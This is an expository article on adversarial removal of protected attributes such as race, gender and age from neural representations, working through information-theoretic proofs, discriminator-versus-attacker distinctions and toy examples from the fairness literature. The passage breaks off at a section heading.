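# Adversarial removal of protected attributes from neural representations: when a discriminator's equilibrium rules out leakage

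## Protected attributes, representations and what counts as leakage

Adversarial removal of protected attributes trains a neural network to encode data about a person in a form that is useful for one task but not for guessing a *protected attribute* $Z$, such as gender, race or age. The network turns an input $X$ (a tweet, a photograph, a hospital record) into a vector of numbers, the *representation* $U$, which later classifiers use to make their decisions. During training, a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to predict $Z$ from $U$, while the first network learns to make those predictions fail.

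People want this for fairness, so that loan and job decisions do not depend on group membership. They also want it for privacy. A phone can compute $U$ locally and send only $U$ to a company's server, but the phone's owner may not want the company to work out their age from it. Several papers argue that once the two networks reach an equilibrium, $U$ contains no information about $Z$. Whether that is true depends on the definitions of "equilibrium" and "no information".

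### A sentiment classifier that also encodes race

Leaving a protected attribute out of the input does not stop a model from inferring it, because other features correlate with it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) gave language models résumés without names or explicit identifiers. The models still recovered ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 (1 is perfect), mostly from cues about language, and gender with F1 between 0.911 and 0.980, mostly from hobbies and extracurricular activities.

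A network can encode a protected attribute even when the attribute doesn't help with its task. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a classifier on 166,000 tweets to predict whether the sentiment was positive or negative. They balanced the data so that knowing the writer's race didn't help predict the sentiment. Then they froze the network and trained a new classifier to predict race from the internal vector the network computed for each tweet. The new classifier was right 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 83.9% for a network trained directly on the tweets to predict race. The race labels were themselves predicted from the writer's location and choice of words, so "race" here is close to "dialect". Elazar and Goldberg call it an extreme case for that reason.

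Protected attributes can also be recovered from larger and newer models. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti in which probes predicted gender, race and socioeconomic status from a language model's activations. The best probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.995, where guessing would score 0.5.

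### The discriminator is not the attacker

In the tweet example, the *encoder* turns the text into a vector, and the *task classifier* predicts sentiment $Y$ from that vector. Adversarial training adds the discriminator. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Adversarial Scrubber, which also puts a small network, the *scrubber*, between the encoder and both the task classifier and the discriminator. In that system, $U$ is the scrubber's output.

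The fresh classifier that Elazar and Goldberg trained on frozen vectors is an *attacker*. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call theirs a probing network. An attacker can have exactly the same architecture as the discriminator, but the discriminator's final score is not a measure of what is left in $U$. Each training step changes the encoder to make this particular discriminator, with its present weights, perform worse. The discriminator may fail because the information has gone, or because the encoder now represents it in a form the discriminator has not yet learned to detect. An attacker is trained after the encoder has stopped changing, and its training can run for any number of steps.

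When Elazar and Goldberg added a discriminator to their tweet classifiers, its accuracy ended at chance, but an attacker could still predict the protected attributes better than chance. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The correlation between predicted and actual attributes fell steadily during training, but a plain logistic regression still recovered considerable information about the attributes afterwards.

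An attacker can also be too weak to detect leakage. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) gave their attacker the same architecture as the discriminator and recovered much more than an earlier evaluation that used logistic regression. So while an attacker that succeeds on fresh data shows that $U$ leaks, a failed attack doesn't rule out leakage, because a stronger attacker might succeed. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) notes the same limit for its own probes of clinical text.

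*Leakage* means any statistical dependence between $U$ and $Z$. Experiments detect it when an attacker predicts $Z$ from $U$ better than the *prior predictor*, the classifier that ignores $U$ and always outputs the overall frequencies of $Z$. The comparison matters because some attributes are easy to guess. If 90% of the people in a dataset are under 40, an attacker could reach 90% accuracy without using $U$. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) argues for the same baseline, counting only the signal that $U$ adds to what population frequencies already give.

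### Entropy, mutual information and the discriminator's loss

*Entropy* measures how uncertain $Z$ is before anyone looks at $U$:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A balanced binary attribute has $H(Z) = \log 2 = 0.693$ nats, or one bit, and one split 80/20 has 0.500 nats.

Now take a toy representation. $Z$ is balanced, and $U$ is a single bit that matches $Z$ for 80% of the people in each group. Anyone who sees $U$ faces an 80/20 split instead of a 50/50 one. The *conditional entropy* $H(Z|U)$ is the uncertainty that remains on average, here 0.500. The *mutual information* is the reduction,

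$$I(U;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z|U) = 0.693 - 0.500 = 0.193,$$

and it is zero exactly when $U$ and $Z$ are independent. "No leakage" means $I(U;Z) = 0$.

Training produces the discriminator's *cross-entropy loss*, but $I(U;Z)$ can't be measured directly from a neural network. For each value $u$, the discriminator outputs probabilities $q(z|u)$, and its loss on one person is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that person's true group. The expected loss is $L(q) = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(Z|U)]$. The prior predictor's loss is $H(Z)$, which equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for a balanced binary attribute, so researchers treat a discriminator loss of 0.693 on such an attribute as the sign of success.

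To see what that number can and can't show, let $p(z|u)$ be the true posterior, meaning the actual share of group $z$ among people with representation $u$. Then split the loss in two:

$$-\log q(Z|U) = -\log p(Z|U) + \log\frac{p(Z|U)}{q(Z|U)}$$

Averaged over the population, the first term is $H(Z|U)$ by definition. The second, for a fixed $u$, averages to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $p(\cdot|u)$ and $q(\cdot|u)$, a measure of how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. So

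$$L(q) = H(Z|U) + \mathbb{E}_U\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot|U)\,\|\,q(\cdot|U))\big].$$

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, and Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) state it for arbitrary variables in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. Subtracting both sides from $H(Z)$ gives the more useful form:

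$$H(Z) - L(q) = I(U;Z) - \mathbb{E}_U[\mathrm{KL}]$$

If the expected loss is below $H(Z)$, then $U$ leaks, and by at least the difference. (This holds for the loss over the population. On its own training examples a network can get below $H(Z)$ by memorising them.) If the loss equals $H(Z)$, all that follows is that the leakage equals the discriminator's average divergence from the posterior. Both could be zero, or both could be large. Here are three discriminators for the toy representation, which leaks 0.193 nats in every row:

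| Probability given to the likelier group | Accuracy | Loss | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (prior predictor) | 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.8 (true posterior) | 80% | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.964 (overconfident) | 80% | 0.694 | 0.194 |

The discriminator in the last row identifies the group correctly four times in five, yet its loss is within a thousandth of the value that is supposed to indicate success.

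Measuring an attacker's accuracy instead of its loss doesn't fix this. Suppose 80% of people belong to group 1, and $U$ splits everyone into two equal halves, one with 90% of its members in group 1 and the other with 70%. The best guess is "group 1" in both halves, so no attacker can beat the prior predictor's accuracy, yet $U$ leaks 0.032 nats. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring inference advantage, the largest difference any attacker can achieve between the two groups in how often it outputs "group 1". The advantage is 0.31 in this example, and it is zero only if $U$ and $Z$ are independent.

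### Best responses and equilibria

The encoder and the discriminator train against each other, so we can treat them as players in a game. A *best response* is a player's globally optimal choice when the other player's choice is fixed. An *equilibrium* is a state in which each player's choice is a best response to the other's.

The identity shows that, for a fixed encoder, the discriminator's best response is the true posterior, and its loss is then exactly $H(Z|U)$. A loss of $H(Z)$ therefore means no leakage if the discriminator is at its best response, but not otherwise. To reach that response, the network has to be large enough to represent the posterior, and training has to find it. Gradient descent can stall at a local optimum, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they cannot guarantee finding a global one.

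A *minimax problem* is slightly different from an equilibrium. One player chooses so as to do as well as possible against the strongest reply. Zhao and colleagues write adversarial removal this way:

$$\min_{\text{encoder, task classifier}}\ \max_{\text{discriminator}}\ \ L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

The discriminator maximises this expression by minimising its own loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of hiding $Z$ relative to task performance. The encoder moves first, so it must account for the discriminator's best response to each encoding, whereas in an equilibrium it only has to be optimal against a fixed discriminator. If the discriminator and the task classifier both have unlimited capacity, their losses reach the conditional entropies $H(Z|U)$ and $H(Y|U)$, and the encoder's problem becomes minimising $H(Y|U) - \lambda H(Z|U)$. The task term discourages the encoder from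 mapping every input to the same constant, which would maximise $H(Z|U)$.

Under these definitions, an equilibrium can have leakage. Zhao and colleagues consider the extreme case where the task label and the protected attribute coincide, $Y = Z$. The encoder then minimizes $(1-\lambda)H(Z|U)$. When $\lambda < 1$, the best encoder preserves as much information about $Z$ as the input allows, and the best discriminator predicts $Z$ from $U$ as accurately as possible. Neither can do better by changing its strategy, so this is an equilibrium.

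### What independence buys: demographic parity

A classifier satisfies *demographic parity* if its decision $\hat Y$ is independent of $Z$. For a yes-or-no decision, this means that all groups have the same acceptance rate. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) defines the parity gap as the absolute difference between two groups' acceptance rates.

If $U$ and $Z$ are independent, every later classifier that uses only $U$ satisfies parity. Let $g(u)$ be the probability that the classifier accepts someone with representation $u$. The acceptance rate in group $z$ is $\sum_u g(u)\,p(u|z)$. Under independence, $p(u|z) = p(u)$, so the rate is the same in every group for any $g$. In the toy example, $U$ depends on $Z$, and a classifier that accepts people whenever $U = 1$ accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. For partial dependence, Gupta and colleagues prove that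 an upper bound on $I(U;Z)$ also gives an upper bound on the parity gap of any decision rule that uses only $U$.

Parity for a single classifier does not imply that $U$ is independent of $Z$. Suppose $U$ has two coordinates, one for sentiment and one for race, and the two are unrelated in the population. A classifier that uses only the first has a parity gap of zero, but an attacker can read race from the second. *FairSplit* (2026) gives a real example. Its theorem bounds the parity gap of a linear classifier on the "fair" part of an embedding, and linear probes on that part predict the attribute with only 50–64% balanced accuracy on frozen features from the image model CLIP. A small non-linear network still recovers the attribute in every setting. Protection against linear classifiers alone is called linear guardedness. Parity is as strong as independence only if it holds for *every* possible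 classifier on $U$. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) uses "perfect demographic parity" for this stronger condition, $I(U;Z) = 0$, which the privacy literature calls "perfect privacy".

Elazar and Goldberg argue that in their balanced setup independence also gives equality of odds, meaning equal acceptance rates across groups among people with the same true label, but this doesn't hold in general. Let the label $Y$ and the group $Z$ be independent fair coins, and let $U$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. $U$ is independent of $Z$, but a classifier that outputs $U$ accepts everyone with label 1 in group 0 and nobody with label 1 in group 1. Anyone who knows $Y$ can also work out $Z$ exactly from $U$, a kind of disclosure that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) calls conditional leakage.

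### What "no leakage" does not cover

Even perfect independence concerns only one attribute in one population. Song and Shmatikov point out that every removal method they know of needs a list of attributes to remove and training examples that represent them. They trained gender classifiers on face images of a single race, so the training data had no variation in race to label or remove. An attacker given the classifiers' representations of faces of four races identified race with 61% to 62% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for guessing. The attacker's accuracy was 62.2% when the classifier had been trained on all races, so training on only one race made almost no difference to the leakage.

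The guarantee can also fail when the population changes. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no non-constant representation can guarantee parity for every classifier under every possible population distribution. A company that removes a protected attribute from its data in one country and deploys in another has to check again whether the guarantee holds.

Some harms arise outside $U$. A lender can look up an applicant's race elsewhere, or set a different threshold for each group. If the task labels record past discrimination, a classifier can accept each group at the same rate and still pick the wrong people within each group. An employer can also hire the same share of male and female applicants while reading the men's applications carefully and choosing among the women at random.

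## The pivotal classifier and the invariant encoder: what an ideal equilibrium implies

Two early papers worked out what adversarial removal achieves when every network is ideal. For some relationships between $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, the output is independent of $Z$, but for others, an ideal encoder trained against an ideal discriminator can still leak information about $Z$.

### A classifier whose scores do not depend on Z

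Physicists train classifiers on simulated particle collisions, and some quantities in the simulation have values that nobody knows exactly. If a classifier's scores shift with one of these quantities, so do the conclusions drawn from them. Statisticians call a quantity a *pivot* if its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown value. In *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016) used a discriminator to make a classifier's output a pivot. Their $Z$ is the unknown quantity, but they point out that the same method works for fairness, with $Z$ as gender or age. The discriminator's only input is the classifier's score, so here $U = f(X)$.

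The two networks play a minimax game over one value function:

$$\min_{f}\ \max_{\text{discriminator}}\ V, \qquad V = L_{\text{task}} - L_{\text{disc}}$$

Both losses are cross-entropies. The algorithm alternates between the networks, holding one fixed while it updates the other. It first takes $K$ gradient steps on the discriminator, each on a fresh batch of examples, to improve its predictions of $Z$. It then takes one step on the classifier to lower the task loss and raise the discriminator's loss.

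Their Proposition 1 states that if a minimax solution exists with value $H(Y|X) - H(Z)$, then the classifier is optimal and its output is independent of $Z$. The proof is short:

1. For a fixed classifier, the best discriminator outputs the true posterior $p(z|u)$, and its loss is $H(Z|U)$. The classifier's problem is then to minimise $L_{\text{task}} - H(Z|U)$.
2. No classifier that sees only $X$ can get its task loss below $H(Y|X)$.
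3. Conditioning can't increase entropy, so $H(Z|U) \le H(Z)$.
4. The value is therefore at least $H(Y|X) - H(Z)$, and it equals this bound only if both inequalities are equalities. $H(Z|U) = H(Z)$ means that $U$ and $Z$ are independent.

The proposition assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity. With limited capacity, the discriminator may be unable to represent the posterior in step 1, and the classifier may be unable to reach the bound in step 2.

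It also assumes that the discriminator is actually at its optimum. The identity for the discriminator's loss from the previous section shows what happens otherwise:

$$V - \big[H(Y|X) - H(Z)\big] = \big[L_{\text{task}} - H(Y|X)\big] + I(U;Z) - \mathbb{E}_U[\mathrm{KL}]$$

With an optimal discriminator, the last term is zero and the other two can't be negative, so the distance from the ideal value is an upper bound on the leakage. With a poor discriminator, the last term can cancel the leakage. For example, if the classifier has the lowest possible task loss and the discriminator always predicts the prior, $V$ equals the ideal value however much $U$ leaks.

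The remaining assumption is that a solution with this value exists. Louppe and colleagues describe the discriminator as a way of selecting, from all the optimal classifiers, one that is also a pivot. But with a cross-entropy loss, the task loss equals $H(Y|X)$ only if the output is the true probability $p(Y=1|X)$ for essentially every input, so all optimal classifiers compute the same function. Training can't change whether that function's output is independent of $Z$ in the population.

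Even when the solution exists, the proposition doesn't show that the algorithm finds it. Louppe and colleagues argue that the classifier should converge if the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round and the classifier's steps are small enough, but they write that convergence for a finite $K$ "remains to be proven".

### A toy problem where the ideal value is out of reach

They tested the method on points in the plane. Points with $Y=0$ come from a Gaussian centred at $(0,0)$, and points with $Y=1$ from a Gaussian centred at $(1, 1+Z)$, where $Z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. When $Z$ is large, the two clouds are far apart and easy to separate, so an ordinary classifier's scores depend visibly on $Z$.

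They then trained this classifier against a discriminator that modelled $Z$ as a mixture of five Gaussians. They ran 200 iterations with $K = 500$, so the discriminator received 100,000 updates and the classifier 200. The task loss rose at first, as the classifier traded accuracy for independence, and later fell. The discriminator's loss tended towards $H(Z) = 1.419$, the entropy of a standard normal. (For a continuous $Z$ this is differential entropy, and the proof works the same way.) The distributions of the scores at $Z = -1$, $0$ and $1$ became almost identical, which is reassuring because this comparison doesn't rely on the discriminator.

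The combined value never reached the ideal, and Louppe and colleagues concluded that no classifier for this problem is both optimal and a pivot. A reviewer for NIPS (2017) objected that the training curves don't prove this, because a small network or incomplete training could leave the same gap. The reviewer is right about the curves, but the conclusion is still correct, because the distribution of the optimal score, $p(Y=1|X)$, depends on $Z$. When $Z$ is very large, nearly all the points with $Y=1$ lie far from the other cloud and get an optimal score close to 1. When $Z=-1$, the clouds overlap and many of those points get middling scores. More capacity or training therefore wouldn't close the gap.

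For such cases, Louppe and colleagues put a weight on the discriminator's loss, $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$, and let the choice of $\lambda$ depend on the classifier's purpose. In their physics experiment, the classifier had to identify decays of a particle called the W boson, and $Z$ recorded whether about 50 other collisions overlapped with the one of interest. They required independence only among the background events. The peak statistical significance of a discovery rose from about 7 without the discriminator to 7.8 with $\lambda = 10$, then fell with $\lambda = 500$. So a physicist who wants the most sensitive search should accept partial independence, but that isn't enough for someone who has promised users that $U$ reveals nothing about them.

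### An encoder, a predictor and a discriminator

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) moved the discriminator from the final score to the representation. In its three-player game, the encoder computes $U$, the predictor estimates $Y$ from $U$, and the discriminator estimates $Z$ from $U$. The encoder and the predictor minimise $L_{\text{task}} - \lambda L_{\text{disc}}$, and the discriminator maximises it.

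Their Claim 1 states that, for a fixed encoder, the best discriminator outputs the true posterior $p(z|u)$ and the best predictor outputs $p(y|u)$. They prove it with a Lagrange multiplier that makes the probabilities for each $u$ sum to 1. The encoder then minimises the objective from the previous section, $H(Y|U) - \lambda H(Z|U)$.

Xie and colleagues call the equilibrium *win-win* if the attribute is irrelevant to the task, as lighting is when recognising people in photographs. Both entropies can then reach their best values together, and the solution is the same for every $\lambda$. They call the equilibrium *competing* if the attribute helps to predict the label, as age may help to predict savings. The two entropies then cannot both reach their best values, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. Xie and colleagues criticise the analysis by Louppe and colleagues for assuming that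 the attribute is irrelevant, which rules out most questions about fairness.

The paper treats $Z$ as irrelevant if $Y$ and $Z$ are independent in the population, which isn't quite enough. Suppose the task is to tell which of two equally likely people is in a photograph, and $Z$ records whether the lights were on, which is an independent coin toss. The photograph shows who it is if the lights were on and is black if they were off. The best possible prediction is certain in the first case and 50/50 in the second, so any $U$ that preserves it also reveals whether the lights were on. An encoder can hide the lighting by encoding each black photograph as one of the two people, chosen at random. The best predictor is then still right 75% of the time, but its confidence is the same for every photograph, and the task loss rises from 0.347 to 0.562 nats. When $\lambda$ is below 0.31, even keeping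 the photograph unchanged gives a better objective value than hiding the lighting completely, so the minimax solution leaks.

A win-win solution exists exactly when $p(Y|X)$ is independent of $Z$, the same condition as in the pivot problem. The condition is necessary because a $U$ that loses nothing about $Y$ determines $p(Y|X)$, and sufficient because the encoder can output $p(Y|X)$ itself. (If the encoder also receives $Z$ as an input, $p(Y|X,Z)$ takes the place of $p(Y|X)$.) The Gaussian toy problem fails this condition too, although its $Y$ and $Z$ are independent.

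Xie and colleagues' lighting experiments fell well short of a win-win. They used photographs of 38 people under five lighting conditions. A classifier could identify the lighting with 96% accuracy from the original images and 57% from the learned representation, while random guessing would score 20%. Accuracy at recognising the person was 89%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. The representation was therefore good for the task but still revealed a lot about the lighting. The training set had only 190 images, and strong shadows may also hide parts of a face, so we can't tell from this result whether the training was imperfect or the ideal was unreachable.

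On an income dataset with age as the attribute, a logistic regression could predict age from their representation only about as accurately as always guessing the majority group. But logistic regression is a weak attacker, and accuracy can miss leakage. The capacity assumption also mattered in practice. In a translation experiment with the source language as $Z$, simple feedforward discriminators didn't work, and they had to use a recurrent network that reads the representation step by step.

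Later proofs make the same idealised assumptions. *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation* (2020) extends the three-player analysis to continuous attributes, and its theorem also assumes that all the players have enough capacity and are trained to their optimum.

### A worked example: labels that agree 80% of the time

We can calculate exactly how much a competing equilibrium leaks in a small example. Let the input be the task label itself, $X = Y$, and let $Y$ and $Z$ each be balanced and equal for 80% of people.

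If the encoder passes $Y$ on unchanged, the task loss is 0. $U$ is then the toy representation from the previous section, with $H(Z|U) = 0.500$ and a leakage of 0.193 nats. If the encoder outputs a constant, nothing leaks, but the predictor can only guess, and both entropies are 0.693. Passing $Y$ on gives the lower objective when

$$0 - 0.500\lambda < 0.693 - 0.693\lambda, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \lambda < \frac{0.693}{0.193} \approx 3.6$$

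An encoder could also add noise. It might erase $Y$ for half the people, replacing it with a blank, or flip it for 10% of them. The table shows the objective for all four encoders at two values of $\lambda$, where lower is better:

| Encoder | Task loss | $H(Z\mid U)$ | Leakage | Objective, $\lambda=1$ | Objective, $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass $Y$ on | 0 | 0.500 | 0.193 | **−0.500** | −2.502 |
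| Erase half | 0.347 | 0.597 | 0.096 | −0.250 | −2.637 |
| Flip 10% | 0.325 | 0.573 | 0.120 | −0.248 | −2.540 |
| Constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | **−2.773** |

No noisy encoder does better than both extremes. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy Constraints*, proved that for a balanced, symmetric pair of bits like this one, the most that $U$ can reveal about $Y$ is proportional to what it leaks about $Z$. In the present notation,

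$$I(U;Y) \le \frac{H(Y)}{I(Y;Z)}\, I(U;Z) \approx 3.6\, I(U;Z)$$

Random erasure achieves equality in this bound. Substituting the bound into the objective shows that the objective is at least a constant plus $(\lambda - 3.6)\,I(U;Z)$. The encoder should therefore leak as much as it can when $\lambda < 3.6$ and nothing when $\lambda > 3.6$. No value of $\lambda$ makes the best encoder hide $Z$ and keep something useful.

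The minimax solution thus leaks 0.193 nats for every $\lambda$ below about 3.6, even though the optimisation has succeeded and the discriminator is optimal. The discriminator predicts $Z$ correctly 80% of the time, and its loss is 0.500, below the 0.693 that would indicate independence. At $\lambda = 1$, Proposition 1 requires a value of $-0.693$, but the lowest possible value is $-0.500$, so the proposition doesn't apply.

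Increasing $\lambda$ past the threshold removes the leakage by destroying the task. For binary data this is unavoidable. The difference between the two groups in how often the encoder outputs $u$ is

$$p(u|Z{=}1) - p(u|Z{=}0) = \big[p(u|Y{=}1) - p(u|Y{=}0)\big]\times(0.8 - 0.2)$$

If the left side is zero, so is the bracket, and $U$ carries no information about $Y$. Asoodeh, Alajaji and Linder (2015), in *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy*, proved this for every dependent pair of binary variables. But they note that if $X$ has more possible values than $Z$, some non-constant $U$ is independent of $Z$, although it may not help predict $Y$.

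The result also depends on the encoder seeing only $Y$. Suppose it sees $Z$ as well. It outputs $Y$ whenever $Y$ and $Z$ differ, and when they agree, it outputs $Y$ a quarter of the time and a blank otherwise. In each group, 20% of people get a 0, 20% get a 1 and 60% get a blank, so the output $U$ is independent of $Z$, but the predictor still learns $Y$ exactly for 40% of people. This amounts to 0.4 bits, or 0.277 nats. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022) proved in *On the Privacy-Utility Trade-off With and Without Direct Access...* that no encoder can release more here without leakage. The general ceiling in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) would be $H(Y|Z)$, or 0.500 nats. With this encoder available, passing $Y$ on stops being optimal at $\lambda = 2.16$ at the latest.

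The encoder that Xie and colleagues used receives $Z$ as an input, so the threshold of 3.6 doesn't apply to their system. Giving the encoder $Z$ also has drawbacks. Someone has to supply $Z$ for every new person, and in this example anyone who knows that $Y=1$ and sees a blank can conclude that $Z=1$.

### A minimax solution is not the same as an equilibrium

Both papers solve a minimax problem instead of looking for an equilibrium. *Domain Adversarial Training* (Acuna, Law and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether an equilibrium exists can depend on whether cooperating players are counted separately or as one. Its example is the cost function $\tfrac12(\omega_1^2 + 4\omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2 - \omega_3^2)$, with two cooperating players and one opponent. At $(0,0,0)$ no player can improve alone, so this is an equilibrium of the three-player game. But the first two players can lower their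 cost from 0 to $-1$ by moving together to $(-1, 1, 0)$, and if they are counted as one player, the game has no equilibrium.

The 80% example behaves in the same way if $U$ is a single bit. With three separate players, setting $U = Y$ is an equilibrium for every $\lambda$, even above 3.6. The predictor assigns probability 1 to $Y = U$, so the task loss would become infinite if only the encoder changed. The constant encoder is also an equilibrium for every $\lambda$, because changing $U$ doesn't reduce the encoder's loss when the outputs of the predictor and the discriminator don't depend on $U$. At $\lambda = 10$, the minimax solution doesn't leak, but there is also an equilibrium that leaks 0.193 nats.

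If the encoder and the predictor move together, no equilibrium exists for any positive $\lambda$. If $U$ leaks, they can swap the meanings of 0 and 1. The predictor then does as well as before, while the discriminator, still using the old code, does worse. If $U$ doesn't leak, it is also useless for the task, and they can gain by passing $Y$ on until the discriminator adapts. A proof about the minimax solution therefore doesn't cover every state in which training might settle. Training also might not settle, since Acuna and colleagues show that gradient descent can fail to converge unless the learning rate is small enough.

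A different objective for the encoder removes the reward for swapping symbols. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) trains the encoder to make the discriminator's output uniform across the groups instead of making it wrong. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves the discriminator exactly as confident as before. In the paper's equilibrium analysis, when the attribute is independent of the task label, the optimal encoder makes the optimal discriminator's output uniform. That can happen only if the attribute is balanced, because the true posterior must average to the overall frequencies of $Z$. When the attribute depends on the task label, the outcome again varies with the weight on hiding the attribute.

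## Adversarial debiasing: a discriminator that sees only the prediction

The proofs by Louppe and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues cover ideal networks, not where gradient descent ends up. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, proved a result about where training converges. Their method, adversarial debiasing, trains a predictor to estimate $Y$ from $X$ and a discriminator to estimate $Z$ from the predictor's output $\hat Y$. During training, $\hat Y$ is a probability rather than a yes-or-no decision, because gradients have to pass through it.

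The discriminator's inputs depend on the definition of fairness. For demographic parity, it receives only $\hat Y$. For *equality of odds*, it also receives the true label $Y$. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this criterion, which requires $\hat Y$ to be independent of $Z$ given $Y$. For yes-or-no decisions, this means both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

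Hardt and colleagues objected that demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups have different base rates. If $Y$ and $Z$ agree for 80% of people, as in the previous section's example, a perfect predictor accepts 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Its parity gap is 0.6, but it makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies equality of odds. A weaker criterion, equality of opportunity, compares the groups only among people with one chosen label, such as those who repay their loans. To enforce it, the discriminator trains only on those people.

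### The update rule and its projection term

Let $\theta$ be the predictor's weights and $\phi$ the discriminator's. Write $g = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}$ and $h = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{disc}}$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the predictor's weights. The discriminator takes ordinary steps to lower its own loss. The predictor takes a step of size $\eta$ against the direction

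$$g - \mathrm{proj}_h\, g - \alpha h$$

The first term lowers the task loss. The second subtracts the part of $g$ that lies along $h$, so that improving at the task doesn't also help the discriminator. The third raises the discriminator's loss, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with $g = (2,2)$, $h = (1,0)$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$. The projection of $g$ onto $h$ is $(2,0)$. The table shows how much each loss changes, to first order, when the predictor uses only some of the terms:

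| Terms used | Direction | Change in task loss | Change in discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | $(2,2)$ | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| $g - \alpha h$ | $(1,2)$ | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| $g - \mathrm{proj}_h\, g$ | $(0,2)$ | −0.04 | 0 |
| All three | $(-1,2)$ | −0.02 | +0.01 |

In the second row, the predictor's update still lowers the discriminator's loss, because the task gradient outweighs the penalty meant to raise that loss. The projection prevents this.

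The projection also changes where training can stop. Without it, the predictor can stop at a point where $g = \alpha h$, because the benefit of leaking a little more equals the penalty. With the projection, the second term cancels the first at such a point, and the predictor keeps moving in the direction that raises the discriminator's loss.

All of this holds only for small steps along exact gradients, and only against the discriminator's current weights. Zhang and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's gradient separately, so an actual training step could still help the discriminator.

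### From convergence to "no advantage"

Proposition 1 assumes that the discriminator's loss $L(\theta,\phi)$ is continuously differentiable, convex in $\phi$ and concave in $\theta$. It also makes three assumptions about the weights:

- Some setting $\theta_0$ makes the predictor give the same output for every input. Setting all weights to zero usually does this.
- Some setting $\phi_0$ makes the discriminator ignore $\hat Y$ and do as well as it can without it. Its loss is then the same for every $\theta$.
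- Training converges to weights $\theta^*$ and $\phi^*$.

The conclusion is that $L(\theta^*,\phi^*) = L(\theta^*,\phi_0)$, so the discriminator gains nothing from using the prediction. The proof is a chain that starts and ends with the same number:

$$L(\theta^*,\phi_0) \ \ge\ L(\theta^*,\phi^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta_0,\phi^*) \ \ge\ L(\theta_0,\phi_0) \ =\ L(\theta^*,\phi_0)$$

1. The discriminator has converged, and its loss is convex in $\phi$, so $\phi^*$ is its best choice against $\theta^*$. Switching to $\phi_0$ can't lower its loss.
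2. The predictor has converged, and the loss is concave in $\theta$. If $\theta_0$ gave the discriminator a higher loss, the predictor would still be moving towards $\theta_0$. This step relies on the projection term, since otherwise the predictor could have stopped at a compromise with the task.
3. When the output is constant, $\phi_0$ is the discriminator's best choice.
4. The loss at $\phi_0$ doesn't depend on $\theta$.

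Every inequality must therefore be an equality. The Adversarial Scrubber's no-leakage proof later reuses this argument for a representation.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most applications of neural networks don't satisfy these assumptions, and add that any proof needs an assumption of concavity. (The proofs in the previous section avoid it, but only by assuming that each network reaches its global optimum.)

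Concavity fails even in tiny models. Let the prediction be $\hat Y = \theta x$ and let the discriminator assign group 1 the probability $\sigma(\phi \hat Y)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Its loss on a member of group 1 is $\log(1+e^{-\phi\theta x})$, which is convex in $\theta$. Unless $\phi = 0$, meaning that the discriminator ignores the prediction, the predictor can raise the average loss without limit by moving $\theta$ further in one direction, so it has no best response.

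### From "no advantage" to fairness

Proposition 2 establishes demographic parity when $Z$ is discrete, the discriminator receives only $\hat Y$, and its cross-entropy loss is $H(Z)$, the lowest that any function of $\hat Y$ can reach. As in Louppe and colleagues' proof, these conditions imply that $\hat Y$ is independent of $Z$. Proposition 3 uses the same argument for a discriminator that also receives $Y$. If its lowest possible loss is $H(Z|Y)$, then $\hat Y$ is independent of $Z$ given $Y$, which is equality of odds.

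Proposition 1 compares $\phi^*$ only with other weights of the same network, so it doesn't establish the condition that the discriminator is optimal among *all* functions. Zhang and colleagues note that a linear discriminator can rule out only a linear relationship between $\hat Y$ and $Z$. Suppose everyone in group 0 gets a score of 0.5, while people in group 1 get 0.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average scores are equal, so a linear discriminator does no better than the prior predictor. But a lender with a cut-off of 0.7 accepts nobody from group 0 and half of group 1.

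### A negative weight on the protected attribute

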